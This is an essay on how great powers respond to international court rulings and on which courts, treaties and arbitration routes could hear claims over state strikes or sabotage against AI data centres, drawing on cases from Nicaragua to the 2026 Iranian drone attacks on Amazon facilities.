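Even if the tribunal rules for Iran in Case A-34, the United States may ignore the ruling. A well-known argument holds that any great power would. The day before the South China Sea award, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison predicted in *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers* (2016) that China would ignore it. He argued that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling that, in its own view, infringed its sovereignty or national security. Realists think power matters more than law between states, and in an update after the award, reposted by DefenceTalk, Allison found it hard to disagree with their claim that the courts in The Hague "are only for small powers".

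### What would count against Allison

The refusals Allison lists did happen. Russia boycotted a case over a Greenpeace ship, Britain kept a marine reserve around the Chagos Islands after arbitrators found it unlawful, and the United States rejected the Nicaragua judgment. But he exaggerates in places. The United States vetoed two draft resolutions that called for compliance with that judgment, while he claims it vetoed six that ordered it to obey.

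The general claim is ambiguous because "accepted" could mean that a government agreed with a ruling or that it did what the ruling required, and governments sometimes denounce a ruling and later carry out much of it. Richard Heydarian, a political scientist in Manila, made this objection in The National Interest's *Can China Really Ignore International Law?* His example of the Greenpeace ship is good, but his example of India accepting a sea boundary with Bangladesh is weaker because India is not a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Koh (2016), in *The great powers and the rule of law*, replied that obeying international law is in the interest of great powers as well as small states, which may be true but does not show that great powers obey it.

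The words "in their view" make the claim close to circular. If Britain obeys a ruling, a defender of Allison can say that Britain never thought its security was at stake, and the only proof offered is that it obeyed. The way out is to look at what the government said before it lost. On that test, the claim is false:

- **Minquiers and Ecrehos.** France claimed sovereignty over these islets near Jersey. In 1953 the ICJ held that they were British, and France accepted the loss.
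- **Chahal.** Britain wanted to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, to India and told the European Court of Human Rights that he threatened national security. In 1996 the judges held that he could not be sent where he risked torture. Britain freed him the same day and changed its procedures for such cases the following year.

A defender could reply that a few islets and one deportation were never vital. This is reasonable, but it narrows the original claim to say that a great power will not stop a military operation or give up territory it holds because a court orders it to. The narrower claim is more plausible, and it is testable because an observer can identify such cases before knowing whether the state obeyed.

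### Ten cases

The table gives each great power's first response and what it did later. The cases are a selection, so a compliance rate calculated from them would be unreliable.

| Case | At stake for the great power | Ruling | First response | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minquiers and Ecrehos, 1953 | France's claim to islets | They are British | Accepted it | Has respected it |
| Nuclear Tests, 1973 | France's nuclear weapons programme | Emergency order to avoid fallout on Australia and New Zealand | Stayed away and kept testing | Tested only underground after 1974 |
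| Gulf of Maine, 1984 | American fishing grounds | Part of Georges Bank is Canadian | Accepted it | Has respected it |
| Nicaragua, 1986 | American influence in Central America | Stop supporting the contras and pay | Rejected it | Ended military aid in 1988; never paid reparation |
| Rainbow Warrior, 1986 | Two French agents in prison abroad | Apologise, pay $7 million and confine the agents to an atoll for three years | Apologised and paid | Took both agents home early |
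| Chahal, 1996 | Britain's power to deport a suspect | Do not send him to India | Freed him | Changed its procedures |
| Arctic Sunrise, 2013–2017 | Russia's control over Arctic drilling sites | Free the ship and crew; later, pay €5.4 million | Stayed away | Freed them; paid €2.7 million in 2019 |
| South China Sea, 2016 | China's claims and bases | Many are unlawful | Declared it void | Tightened its hold |
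| Ukraine v. Russia, 2022 | Russia's war | Emergency order to suspend the invasion | Kept fighting | Defended itself in court and brought counter-claims |
| Certain Iranian Assets, 2023 | American court awards to victims of terrorism | Compensate Iran | Claimed victory | Amount still undecided |

France's response in the *Nuclear Tests* cases was as defiant as any American one. Australia and New Zealand sued in May 1973 to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the air above Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia. France's optional-clause declaration excluded activities connected with national defence, so the applicants also relied on a 1928 treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes. France replied that the ICJ plainly had no jurisdiction, and it sent nobody to the hearings. In June the court ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries.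 France tested that summer and again in 1974. In January 1974 it gave notice ending its optional-clause declaration, which it has never replaced, and left the 1928 treaty.

The Court never decided whether the tests were legal. In 1974 the French president and his ministers said publicly that France would move its testing underground after that year's series. In December the judges held, by nine votes to six, that these statements were a binding promise and had ended the dispute. France kept the promise. When it announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to revive the case, but the Court refused because the original dispute concerned atmospheric tests. Australia and New Zealand got most of what they had asked for, but France chose the terms and the date. The lawsuits added to the diplomatic pressure on France, and there is no good way to separate their effect from the rest.

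Russian forces seized the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* in September 2013 and detained the 30 people on board after activists tried to climb an oil platform. The ship flew the Dutch flag, so the Netherlands began an Annex VII arbitration under UNCLOS. In November, when Russian courts were already granting bail, the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg ordered Russia to release the ship and the people in return for a bond. Russia's parliament passed an amnesty in December, shortly before the country hosted the Winter Olympics, and the ship was free by the following summer. Two scholars writing for AMTI pointed out that Russia had eventually done everything the tribunal asked, although Russian officials said they were applying their own law.

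Arbitrators later found the seizure illegal and set compensation at €5.4 million. Russia was refusing to pay anything when Allison wrote, but in May 2019 it settled with the Netherlands for half that sum. AMTI says Russia was flexible because the seizure was an isolated incident between two countries, so it lost little by backing down. China would lose more by leaving its artificial islands.

French agents sank the Greenpeace ship **Rainbow Warrior** in Auckland harbour in July 1985 because it was about to protest against French nuclear tests at Mururoa. The explosions killed a photographer. This is the closest case to covert sabotage of an AI facility. France soon agreed to apologise and pay compensation, but it also wanted the release of two agents who were serving ten-year sentences in New Zealand. It agreed to let the UN Secretary-General settle the dispute, and under the settlement the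 two were moved to a French atoll for three years. New Zealand then had no leverage, and France brought both home early. Arbitrators found in 1990 that France had broken the agreement.

### The same government, obeying and refusing

Comparing different countries makes it hard to tell whether the stakes or the government explain the result. Two cases involving the United States under the same administration allow a better comparison. In October 1984, ICJ judges drew the boundary in the Gulf of Maine, and the United States accepted it. That dispute was with a friendly country over fish and seabed, and the United States had wanted a ruling. In November, the Court accepted jurisdiction over Nicaragua's case, which involved an adversary and a covert war, and the United States withdrew from the case.

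The other comparison involves the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panels decide trade disputes. In 2003 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against American tariffs on steel, and President Bush lifted them within a month, as the European Union prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American exports. In December 2022 WTO panels ruled against newer American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States had justified these tariffs, unlike the earlier ones, on grounds of national security. It rejected the rulings and said it would not let the WTO judge its security.

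Defiance was also easier by 2022. The WTO's appeal body had stopped working in 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, so a losing state could stall a case by appealing to a body with no judges. Many economists also doubted that the tariffs had much to do with security. A government can call a matter vital because it wants to disobey, which is another reason not to judge the stakes by the label alone.

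Antonio Carpio, a retired justice of the Philippine Supreme Court, wrote in Inquirer's *Why great powers comply with arbitral rulings* (2020) that China had complied with all 12 WTO rulings against it, in ways the winners accepted. Marchuk, in *Powerful States and International Law*, calls the Chinese approach "compartmentalized" because China supports the enforcement of economic law, which helps it trade, but is much less willing to accept outside judgment on human rights or sovereignty. A country that wins a WTO case can also impose tariffs in return, with the organisation's permission, while the ICJ offers no comparable remedy.

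### What the compliance studies counted

Scholars of the ICJ's record report much more obedience than Allison's essay suggests. Paulson (2004), in *Compliance with final judgments of the International Court of Justice since 1987*, found that most judgments had won full compliance. He defined compliance as accepting a judgment as final and reasonably performing its obligations in good faith. Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, examined the cases after Nicaragua in which the winner complained of disobedience, and still concluded that almost all the Court's decisions had achieved "substantial, albeit imperfect, compliance". Jones, in *Why Comply*, examined judgments on the merits since 1986 and found none that a state had deliberately and ceaselessly rejected.

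The newest count shows lower compliance. In *Patience and Perseverance*, Webb reviewed the 20 final judgments of roughly the decade to 2024. Of the 13 that required something and that she graded by level of compliance, states had complied fully with five (38 per cent), partly with four and not at all with four, so 69 per cent had at least some compliance. Another five judgments imposed no obligation, and the remaining two fall outside these groups.

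With so few cases, changing a few debatable grades would change the overall result. Webb counts Uganda as fully compliant in its case with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, although her evidence is that it had paid the first of five annual instalments of $65 million. She counts the United States among the four that did not comply, for *Certain Iranian Assets*, although in mid-2024 it and Iran still had months left to agree on compensation. She also thinks timing matters a great deal, and cites a boundary dispute between El Salvador and Honduras. The ICJ ruled in 1992, and the two countries finished marking the border in 2006.

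A broad definition of defiance can make it look more common. *Non-Compliance with the International Court of Justice* (Srulevitch, 2004) lists 13 states as having defied the Court, including France for its nuclear tests. Srulevitch wrote it for a group of American Jewish organisations just before the Court's advisory opinion on Israel's separation barrier. His list includes Morocco, which sent 350,000 civilians into Western Sahara after an advisory opinion, although states are not legally bound to follow such opinions.

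These studies reveal little about great powers. Paulson, Llamzon and Jones all begin after the Nicaragua judgment, so they omit the most famous refusal to comply. They consider only final judgments of the ICJ, so they would also exclude the South China Sea award and the 2022 order to Russia. Constanze Schulte's 2004 book also covers emergency orders, and Webb quotes her surprise at how much worse states' compliance was with those orders than with judgments.

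Since 1986, only a few final ICJ judgments have gone at least partly against great powers. The United States lost *LaGrand*, *Avena* and *Certain Iranian Assets*, France lost a narrow point to Djibouti, and Russia lost part of Ukraine's older case against it. These are far too few to calculate a compliance rate, and none of the judgments ordered a great power to stop using force.

### The disputes that never reach a court

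A compliance rate also depends on which disputes reach judgment. Suppose states would obey a court in 40 of 100 disputes. If they consent to a hearing only in those 40 and five others, the court's compliance rate will be 89 per cent. If the court had jurisdiction over all 100, the rate would be 40 per cent, even though no government had become less willing to obey. This **selection bias** is likely to be severe for great powers, since four of the five great powers have no optional-clause declaration and the fifth can change the terms of its declaration overnight.

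Governments have become warier of consenting to the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance. Llamzon cites figures from the American law professor Eric Posner showing that states made 9.7 treaties a year with clauses granting it between 1946 and 1965, but only 1.3 a year between 1986 and 2004. Llamzon also speculates that compliance improved after Nicaragua because the Court became more cautious about accepting jurisdiction. Settlements, by contrast, lower the measured compliance rate because they remove disputes in which the respondent was willing to pay. The settlement over Iran Air Flight 655, for example, does not count as compliance with a ruling.

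Llamzon's main finding, that the source of the Court's jurisdiction was a poor predictor of compliance, partly answers the worry about selection. The Japanese judge Shigeru Oda had warned that states would comply if they had agreed to a particular case but disobey if they came to court unwillingly. Unwilling respondents are also common, since states bring few cases by special agreement. But signing a treaty with a jurisdiction clause and never leaving it is still a form of selection, and the finding is based mostly on smaller states.

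Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams argued in *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004) that states might obey a court even if it cannot punish them, because its ruling helps two governments settle on one outcome when both would rather have any agreed line than keep fighting. This argument fits boundary disputes well but applies poorly to a preventive strike, where the attacker would rather destroy the rival's facility than reach an agreement that leaves it running.

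Posner and John Yoo argued in 2005 that tribunals work best when states keep some control over them, for instance by choosing the arbitrators, because states will avoid or ignore independent judges who might serve other interests. Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied that Posner and Yoo had dismissed two very successful independent courts, the European Union's court and the European Court of Human Rights, as special cases.

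Much of that dispute is about whether Europe is a special case. Tumonis (2014) thinks it is a fallacy to infer from the success of courts in particular regions or fields that international courts in general are promising. The human rights court's experience with Russia supports him. Russia was subject to the court until 2022, but in January 2017 the Russian Constitutional Court held that Russia need not pay the €1.87 billion that the European court had awarded to shareholders of the oil company Yukos. *Chahal* is therefore good evidence about Britain but weaker evidence about great powers in general.

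### Attacking the court itself

A government can also try to stop a court from functioning. The United States has gone furthest against the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals. It never joined the ICC, but the court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory by anyone, including Americans. The court has investigated American conduct in Afghanistan, and in 2024 it issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister of Israel, which is not a member either.

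The American objection to the ICC rests on consent, the same principle that limits the ICJ. Marc Weller, in EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026), takes the objection seriously but thinks it fails. Any state may try foreigners for crimes on its own soil, so France can try an American soldier for a crime in Paris without Washington's consent. For the worst crimes, a state may try foreigners wherever they acted. Weller argues that a group of states should therefore be able to hand that power to a shared court. The ICC also argues that its founders could create an institution with authority towards every state, as the UN's founders did. Weller finds this less convincing and calls it "somewhat daring", but the argument about territory seems enough without it.

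President Trump signed an executive order authorizing sanctions in February 2025, and by that August the United States had sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, two deputy prosecutors and six judges, according to UN News' *International Criminal Court* (2025). In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to take the court apart "brick by brick, if necessary", as JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) reported. In August he added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, to the sanctions list. Russia was the only other country to have sanctioned her, according to Shelton's *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer* (2026).

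On 9 October the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as a whole. The order blocks the court's assets in the United States and bars Americans from most dealings with it. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," Rubio said, as quoted in Lee's *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026). A 180-day licence, which expires on 7 April 2027, permits the transactions that keep the court running. The State Department said this would give member countries time to make progress on American concerns, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026).

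US sanctions were already harming the International Criminal Court by the end of November. Naharnet's *Under sanctions from Washington, International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026), an Associated Press report, described payment problems and a medical project for victims that was delayed by more than a year because a partner organisation pulled out. Members had to move their annual meeting from New York to The Hague. Seven countries had announced their withdrawal from the court within a year, and Chad cited the United States as a reason.

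The International Criminal Court's 125 members disagree about how to respond to US sanctions. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (Van den Berg, 2026) reported that members were choosing who might lead talks with Washington but were unlikely to agree on reforms. The United States wants the court to try only members' nationals. Several diplomats said privately that members could clarify the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urges the European Commission to activate the EU's blocking statute before the licence expires. That law could forbid European companies to comply with the sanctions. Three ICC judges have sued the American government, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

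The campaign against the ICC suggests that these courts are not only for small powers, since a government would be unlikely to go to such trouble over a court that could not affect it. ICC members have promised to arrest suspects who enter their territory, so a warrant can restrict an official's travel even if his own government rejects it. The ICJ depends on the losing state to carry out a judgment, so a great power has less reason to attack it. But judges have now been sanctioned, and arbitrators hearing a case about an American or Russian strike would know that the same could happen to them.

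### What to expect when a state calls the matter vital

In 1973, 1984 and 2022, the ICJ issued emergency orders telling great powers to restrain military activity. France kept testing nuclear weapons, the United States kept backing the contras, and Russia continued its invasion of Ukraine. Three cases are a small sample, but the outcome was the same each time, so a state facing an ongoing campaign against its AI facilities should assume that the attacker would ignore such an order.

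Great powers are more likely to pay compensation for a finished act than to give up a policy. Russia paid for seizing the *Arctic Sunrise* and France for sinking the *Rainbow Warrior*, and neither had to abandon a policy. Payment may take years, fall short of the award and come without an admission of fault. The outcome depends heavily on what the two governments want from each other by then. Webb quotes a Ukrainian spokesman who expects Russia to comply in full "one day", when it wants to rejoin the "family of civilised nations". Nicaragua's experience suggests that the victim's government may change before any payment is made, and that the new government may drop the claim.

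A single strike on a data centre could resemble these finished acts, in that the attacker would have nothing to hand back and the compensation might be small beside its defence budget. But a state that struck to stop a rival from building superintelligence would probably want to keep the threat of striking again, and paying under a judgment that called the first strike illegal would weaken that threat. It would be more likely to reject the ruling while it feared the rival's programme, and to consider a settlement only once that fear had passed.

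## Which courts could hear a case about a strike on an AI facility

If the United States or China attacked the other's data centres, no court could rule directly on whether the attack was an unlawful use of force. A few narrower claims are possible, depending on where the facility is, who attacks it and with what weapon.

### The data centres hit in 2026

The closest real examples are the strikes on data centres during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran attacked neighbouring states, and on 1 March its drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported Amazon's statement that drones had "directly struck" both and that a strike near a third site, in Bahrain,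 had damaged it. Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) reported that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

The attacks on Amazon did lasting damage. The company gave customers about $150 million in credits, and its insurance did not cover the loss, according to Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026), and The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted* (2026) reported that satellite images supported the claim. In mid-September Amazon still could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its Emirati zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).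 CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* reported that some customers lost their data permanently.

In wartime, a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Just Security found no public evidence in March that any army was using these three centres. Whether a court could apply that test to Iran is a separate question, which three hypothetical cases help answer.

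### An American strike on a data centre in China

China could not use the optional clause, since neither country has a declaration in force. It has no friendship treaty with the United States either. That leaves treaties on other subjects, and the two governments have closed off most of those:

- **The Genocide Convention.** Both have reservations to the article that allows suits at the ICJ. Bombing servers is not genocide anyway, and Ukraine's case showed that misusing the convention as a pretext does not breach it.
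- **The 1997 convention on terrorist bombings.** It sends disputes to arbitration and then to the ICJ, but members may opt out, and both countries did. It also excludes what a state's armed forces do in their official duties, if other international law governs it.
- **The 1971 Montreal Convention on attacks against civil aviation.** The United States accepts its dispute clause, but China opted out and so cannot use it.
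- **UNCLOS.** The United States never joined.

The remaining treaty is the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which has 193 members, including every country in these four cases. It recognises each state's sovereignty over its airspace and forbids military aircraft to fly over another member's territory without permission. A similar rule covers pilotless aircraft. If two members cannot settle a dispute about the convention by negotiation, either may take it to the 36-state Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. A Council member may not vote on its own dispute. The loser can appeal to the ICJ, and members cannot opt out of the procedure.

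States do bring claims to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization. In May 2025 the Council upheld claims by Australia and the Netherlands that Russia was responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Russia appealed to the ICJ that September.

A 2020 ICJ ruling suggests that a complaint about flying without permission could also bring in the legality of the bombing itself. Qatar had complained to the Council that four Arab neighbours had closed their airspace to its aircraft. They answered that the closure was a lawful countermeasure against Qatar's support for terrorism, and that the Council had no authority to judge that defence. The ICJ held that the Council could consider it as far as necessary to decide the aviation dispute. If American bombers flew into China and the United States pleaded self-defence, the Council, and the ICJ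 on appeal, might have to decide whether the plea was valid.

China would still face serious difficulties. Article 89 of the convention preserves the "freedom of action" of states affected by war, and the United States would surely argue that the strike had started one. Ballistic missiles are not aircraft, and lawyers could dispute whether cruise missiles are. The Council's members are also diplomats, and many would rather not judge a great power's use of force. China's argument is untested, but it is stronger than any it could make under another treaty.

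China could also ask the United States to consent after the attack, either by filing a suit and inviting it to accept the Court's jurisdiction or by proposing a special agreement. The United States tried the first method in the 1950s, when it sued the Soviet Union over attacks on American military aircraft. The Soviet Union refused to consent, and the Court removed the cases from its list. The United States would have even less reason to agree, because it would have just decided that stopping a Chinese AI project was worth an act of war.

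### Chinese sabotage of an American training cluster

The same gaps would keep the United States from bringing a case if China sabotaged a computer cluster training an AI model in Texas. The Chicago Convention would not help either, unless the saboteurs used drones.

If Chinese intelligence officers planted explosives, the convention on terrorist bombings would fit this case better than the first. It covers attacks on an "infrastructure facility", which includes privately owned communications services, and its exclusion for armed forces might not cover spies. The United States could demand that China prosecute or extradite the bombers. But it could not take a refusal to the ICJ, because both governments opted out of the clause that gives the court jurisdiction. Even if China withdrew its reservation, it could still invoke the American one to block the case.

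A state would have even less legal basis for a case over a cyberattack that corrupted the training run. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024 with a clause that can lead to the ICJ, but members may opt out of that clause too. The convention mainly commits governments to punishing hackers and sharing evidence, and does not commit them to staying out of each other's networks.

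The owner of the cluster has slightly better prospects in American courts. Foreign states are normally immune from suit there, but Congress made an exception for certain wrongful acts that cause injury or damage in the United States. In 1980 a federal court used it to hold Chile liable for a car bomb that killed the exiled diplomat Orlando Letelier in Washington. The owner could therefore have a claim if foreign agents set fire to the building. The exception would probably not cover hackers working from China. In 2017 a federal appeals court threw out a suit by a man in Maryland who accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware, because part of the wrong took place abroad. Even an owner who won would have trouble collecting.

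### An attack in Japan, the Netherlands or the Emirates

Some countries host computers that matter to another country's war. Just Security notes that Israeli military intelligence reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. An attacker might also prefer a target in a third country because a strike there would be less likely to start a war with its rival.

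Japan and the Netherlands both accept the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. The Dutch declaration, as the United Nations reproduces it, excludes only disputes over events more than a hundred years old. Neither country could sue the United States or China on this basis, because the attacker must also have accepted compulsory jurisdiction, and neither power has. Britain is the only great power that either country could sue this way, but it requires six months' notice of a claim and could change its declaration in that time.

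Accepting the clause is often not enough either, because many governments exclude military matters:

| State | Disputes its declaration excludes |
|---|---|
| India | Hostilities, self-defence and measures to protect national security |
| Pakistan | Hostilities, self-defence and "all matters related to the national security" of Pakistan |
| Hungary | Hostilities, war and self-defence in which Hungary is or may become involved |
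| Latvia | Sending forces abroad, and military use of Latvian territory |

If India bombed a Pakistani data centre, both countries' declarations would bar the case. Like Romania, India would struggle to use the clause if a country without such a reservation attacked it.

Some states' declarations would stop a victim from accepting the clause after an attack and suing at once. Iran did something similar in June 2023, when it accepted jurisdiction over disputes about state immunity and sued Canada within days. Canada responded that August by narrowing its own declaration, the change that Penny regards as an effective withdrawal. The declaration now excludes cases brought by any state that accepted the clause less than twelve months before suing. India, Italy and several others have the same rule. Since 2007, Japan has excluded states that accept the clause only to bring a case against it, according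 to *ICJ and Japan*, published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

**Friendship treaties** give Japan and the Netherlands a way to sue the United States at the ICJ. *U.S. Treaties* (2012), by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, lists 35 countries that had such treaties with the United States in June 2012. Some of the older treaties have no ICJ clause, but those with Japan and the Netherlands do. The United Nations' *Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation* (1955) contains the treaty with Japan, signed in 1953, and Expatax's *Dutch American Friendship Treaty (DAFT)* reproduces the Dutch treaty of 1956. In a note in the Virginia Journal of International Law, Harper considers whether other states could use treaties like these to challenge American sanctions, as Iran did.

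These treaties protect freedom of commerce between the two countries. Under *Oil Platforms*, which Iran lost on this point, the claimant must show that the attack interrupted trade actually going on between them. An attack on a data centre in Osaka that sold computing to American customers would probably meet that test, but an attack on a government laboratory that trained models for Japan's own use probably would not. The United States would plead essential security, and the judges would probably examine the plea as they did in Iran's case. It could also end either treaty on a year's notice, which would stop later suits.

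Neither treaty helps against China. Japan and China promised in their 1978 treaty of peace and friendship to settle disputes peacefully and refrain from force. That promise fits an attack on a data centre far better than any clause about commerce, but the treaty has no clause that sends disputes to a court. The Emirates are worse off than Japan because they have no optional-clause declaration and are not on the American list. Taiwan is on the list, but it is not a UN member and cannot sue at the ICJ.

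UNCLOS matters if the target is at sea. Undersea cables connect data centres on different continents, and companies may one day put AI computers on ships. China, Japan and the Netherlands have all joined the treaty, which lets every state lay cables across the high seas and requires each to make it a crime for its ships to break them deliberately. If a Chinese ship cut a cable off Japan, Japan could begin arbitration without China's further consent. China would invoke its exclusion for military activities, but that would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the ship was an ordinary fishing boat. If China insisted on that claim, Japan would have to prove that the Chinese government had sent the ship. Neither country could bring such a case against the United States, which has not joined the treaty.

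### Iran's attacks on the Emirates and Bahrain

Iran's declaration accepting the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction covers only the immunity of states and their property, and the Emirates and Bahrain have made no such declaration. The friendship treaty between the United States and Iran ended in 2019, so Washington cannot use it to bring a case on Amazon's behalf. Iran and the Emirates have not joined UNCLOS. The Emirates and Bahrain have reservations to the ICJ clause in the Genocide Convention. In May 2025, the Court removed Sudan's genocide case against the Emirates from its list because of the Emirates' reservation.

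Aviation law is again the best prospect. On 31 March 2026 the ICAO Council condemned Iran for violating the airspace of seven countries, including the Emirates and Bahrain, and deplored its use of military drones against civilian infrastructure. The Council was acting on a protest from Kuwait, according to GDN Online, a Bahraini news site. The decision was political rather than judicial and awarded no compensation. But it shows that the Council was willing to treat the drone attacks as a breach of the Chicago Convention, which the Emirates or Bahrain would have to establish first in a formal case. Iran would reply that Article 89 applies because of its war with them.

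Iran also struck international airports, which a 1988 protocol to the Montreal Convention protects. Abgaryan and Khachatryan argue in *Not Just a Bilateral Matter* (2026) that a state which must punish such attacks may not carry them out itself, and that every party to the convention has a legal interest in seeing it obeyed. The ICJ has applied the first argument to genocide. In 2019, however, it held that the convention against terrorism financing does not cover financing by a state, so that argument may not extend to aviation. A stronger claim would be that Iran has failed to prosecute those responsible. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain included such a claim in their 2023 suit over an airliner Iran shot down in 2020.

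None of this covers a data centre, except perhaps one whose servers were running air traffic control. The Gulf states could therefore have a better case over a damaged terminal than over the loss of much of their cloud computing.

### When the state that matters is absent

A victim that cannot sue the attacker might instead sue a country that helped. For example, China might sue Japan for letting American bombers use its bases. The **Monetary Gold** rule often prevents this, because the ICJ cannot decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that has not consented to its jurisdiction. Lawyers call the absent state an indispensable third party, the heading Tomuschat (2019) uses in his commentary on the Court's jurisdiction.

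The rule is named after gold belonging to Albania's national bank that German forces took from Rome in 1943. After the war, Britain, France and the United States had to decide who should receive it. Britain wanted it as payment for the damages Albania owed over the mines in the Corfu Channel. Italy sued all three governments at the ICJ, claiming the gold on the ground that Albania had wrongly nationalised the bank. In 1954 the judges held that they could not rule on Italy's claim, because they would have to decide whether Albania had broken the law and Albania had not agreed to take part.

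Portugal lost on the same ground in 1995. It had sued Australia for making a treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied. The Court could not judge Australia without first deciding whether Indonesia was entitled to make the treaty.

The rule does not apply merely because a judgment would embarrass or affect an absent state. In 1984 the Court rejected an American argument that Nicaragua's case against the United States could not proceed without El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. In 1992 it let Nauru sue Australia alone over mined-out phosphate lands that Australia had administered jointly with Britain and New Zealand, because it could judge Australia's part separately. If two countries sabotaged a data centre together, the victim could therefore sue whichever one had consented to the Court's jurisdiction.

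A case is difficult to hear when one state's fault depends on another's. Japan, for example, would be responsible for lending its bases only if the American strike was unlawful, so the Court would have to judge the United States in its absence.

The same problem would arise with Iran's claims against Gulf states. The Emirates host the American air base at Al Dhafra, and Bahrain hosts the US Fifth Fleet (Opinio Juris, *Gulf States and Iran*, 2026). In April, Iran wrote to the Security Council to demand compensation from five Arab states, including these two, accusing them all of letting the United States and Israel attack from their territory (The National, 2026). The Emirates had announced in January that they would not allow such attacks. Even if the ICJ had jurisdiction over Iran's claim, it would have to decide whether the American and Israeli attacks were lawful, and the Monetary Gold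 principle would probably prevent it from doing so without the consent of the United States and Israel.

A claim by the Emirates against Iran would be in a better position. Iran would plead self-defence against the United States, but the judges could assume that the American attack was unlawful and still hold that it gave Iran no right to bomb an Amazon building in the Emirates. They would need to rule on American conduct only if they found that an unlawful American attack could justify the bombing.

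### Claims by the owner of the building

Companies cannot sue at the ICJ, but thousands of investment treaties let a company from one country bring an arbitration against another country where it has invested (the host state). The host promises, among other things, to give foreign property protection and security. The attacking state has made the company no such promise unless the company also has an investment in that state that the attack harmed.

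Amazon could bring a claim against Bahrain under the 1999 investment treaty between Bahrain and the United States, but not against Iran. The United States has no such treaty with the Emirates, so Amazon could bring a claim against the Emirates only if it had invested through a subsidiary in a country that has one.

A host government must take reasonable care, but it does not guarantee safety. In the best-known precedent, from 1990, arbitrators ordered Sri Lanka to pay $460,000 over a shrimp farm part-owned by a Hong Kong company and destroyed during a military operation against Tamil rebels. They ruled against the government because it had not tried less dangerous ways to remove suspected rebels from the farm. Bahrain could answer that it did what it could against a barrage of missiles and drones, and it would probably win. Amazon also has good commercial reasons not to sue a government whose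 permission it needs to rebuild.

An attacker can face arbitration if it takes over the territory where the facility stands. After Russia seized Crimea, Ukrainian companies brought claims under a 1998 investment treaty between the two countries, and arbitrators accepted that Crimea counted as Russian territory for the purposes of the treaty. They awarded the energy company Naftogaz about $5 billion in 2023. A state that captured a data centre and kept it might face a similar claim, but not if it destroyed the data centre from a distance.

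### Prosecutions and human rights claims

The International Criminal Court can try leaders for the crime of aggression, which includes planning or ordering a bombardment that manifestly violates the UN Charter. This definition fits a strike on a data centre better than most of the treaties above do. But when members gave the court power over this crime, they excluded acts committed by non-members' nationals or on a non-member's territory. The United States, China, Iran, the Emirates and Bahrain are all non-members, so the exclusion covers all four cases. Members considered removing the exclusion in July 2025 but postponed the decision. The Security Council could refer a case despite the exclusion, but any great power could veto the referral.

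The International Criminal Court can try anyone who commits a war crime on a member's territory, and Japan and the Netherlands are both members. An American or Chinese commander who deliberately attacked a civilian data centre in either country could be prosecuted if the attack took place in an armed conflict. A missile strike on another state would normally start one.

The Emirates and Bahrain could still give the court the same power, without becoming members, by accepting its jurisdiction over war crimes on their soil. Iran could do so too. An Iranian official has named the court as one possible venue for complaints against American and Israeli leaders, according to *Iran pursues legal action against Trump, Netanyahu in three European countries* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. But Iran could not limit the court's jurisdiction to its enemies, so prosecutors could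 also investigate Iranian officers, possibly including those who ordered the attacks on Amazon.

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints only against its 46 member states, so it could not hear a case against the United States, China or Iran. If Britain or France attacked a data centre, it might hear a complaint from a company over its property or from a family over a death. Such a complaint could fail because a state owes human rights obligations only to people within its jurisdiction. In 2001 the court rejected a case over NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade because bombing people from the air did not bring them within the jurisdiction of the states responsible. It took a broader view in July 2025, when it held Russia answerable for attacks across Ukraine, but those attacks formed part of a long campaign to take control of territory, and a single air strike looks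 more like the Belgrade case.

The table below gives the result for each route. "Possible" means that a court or tribunal could arguably hear the claim, not that the claim would succeed.

| Route | American strike on China | Chinese sabotage in the United States | Attack by either on Japan, the Netherlands or the Emirates | Iran's attacks on the Emirates and Bahrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional clause | No: neither accepts it | No: neither accepts it | No: the attacker does not accept it | No: Iran accepts it only for immunity |
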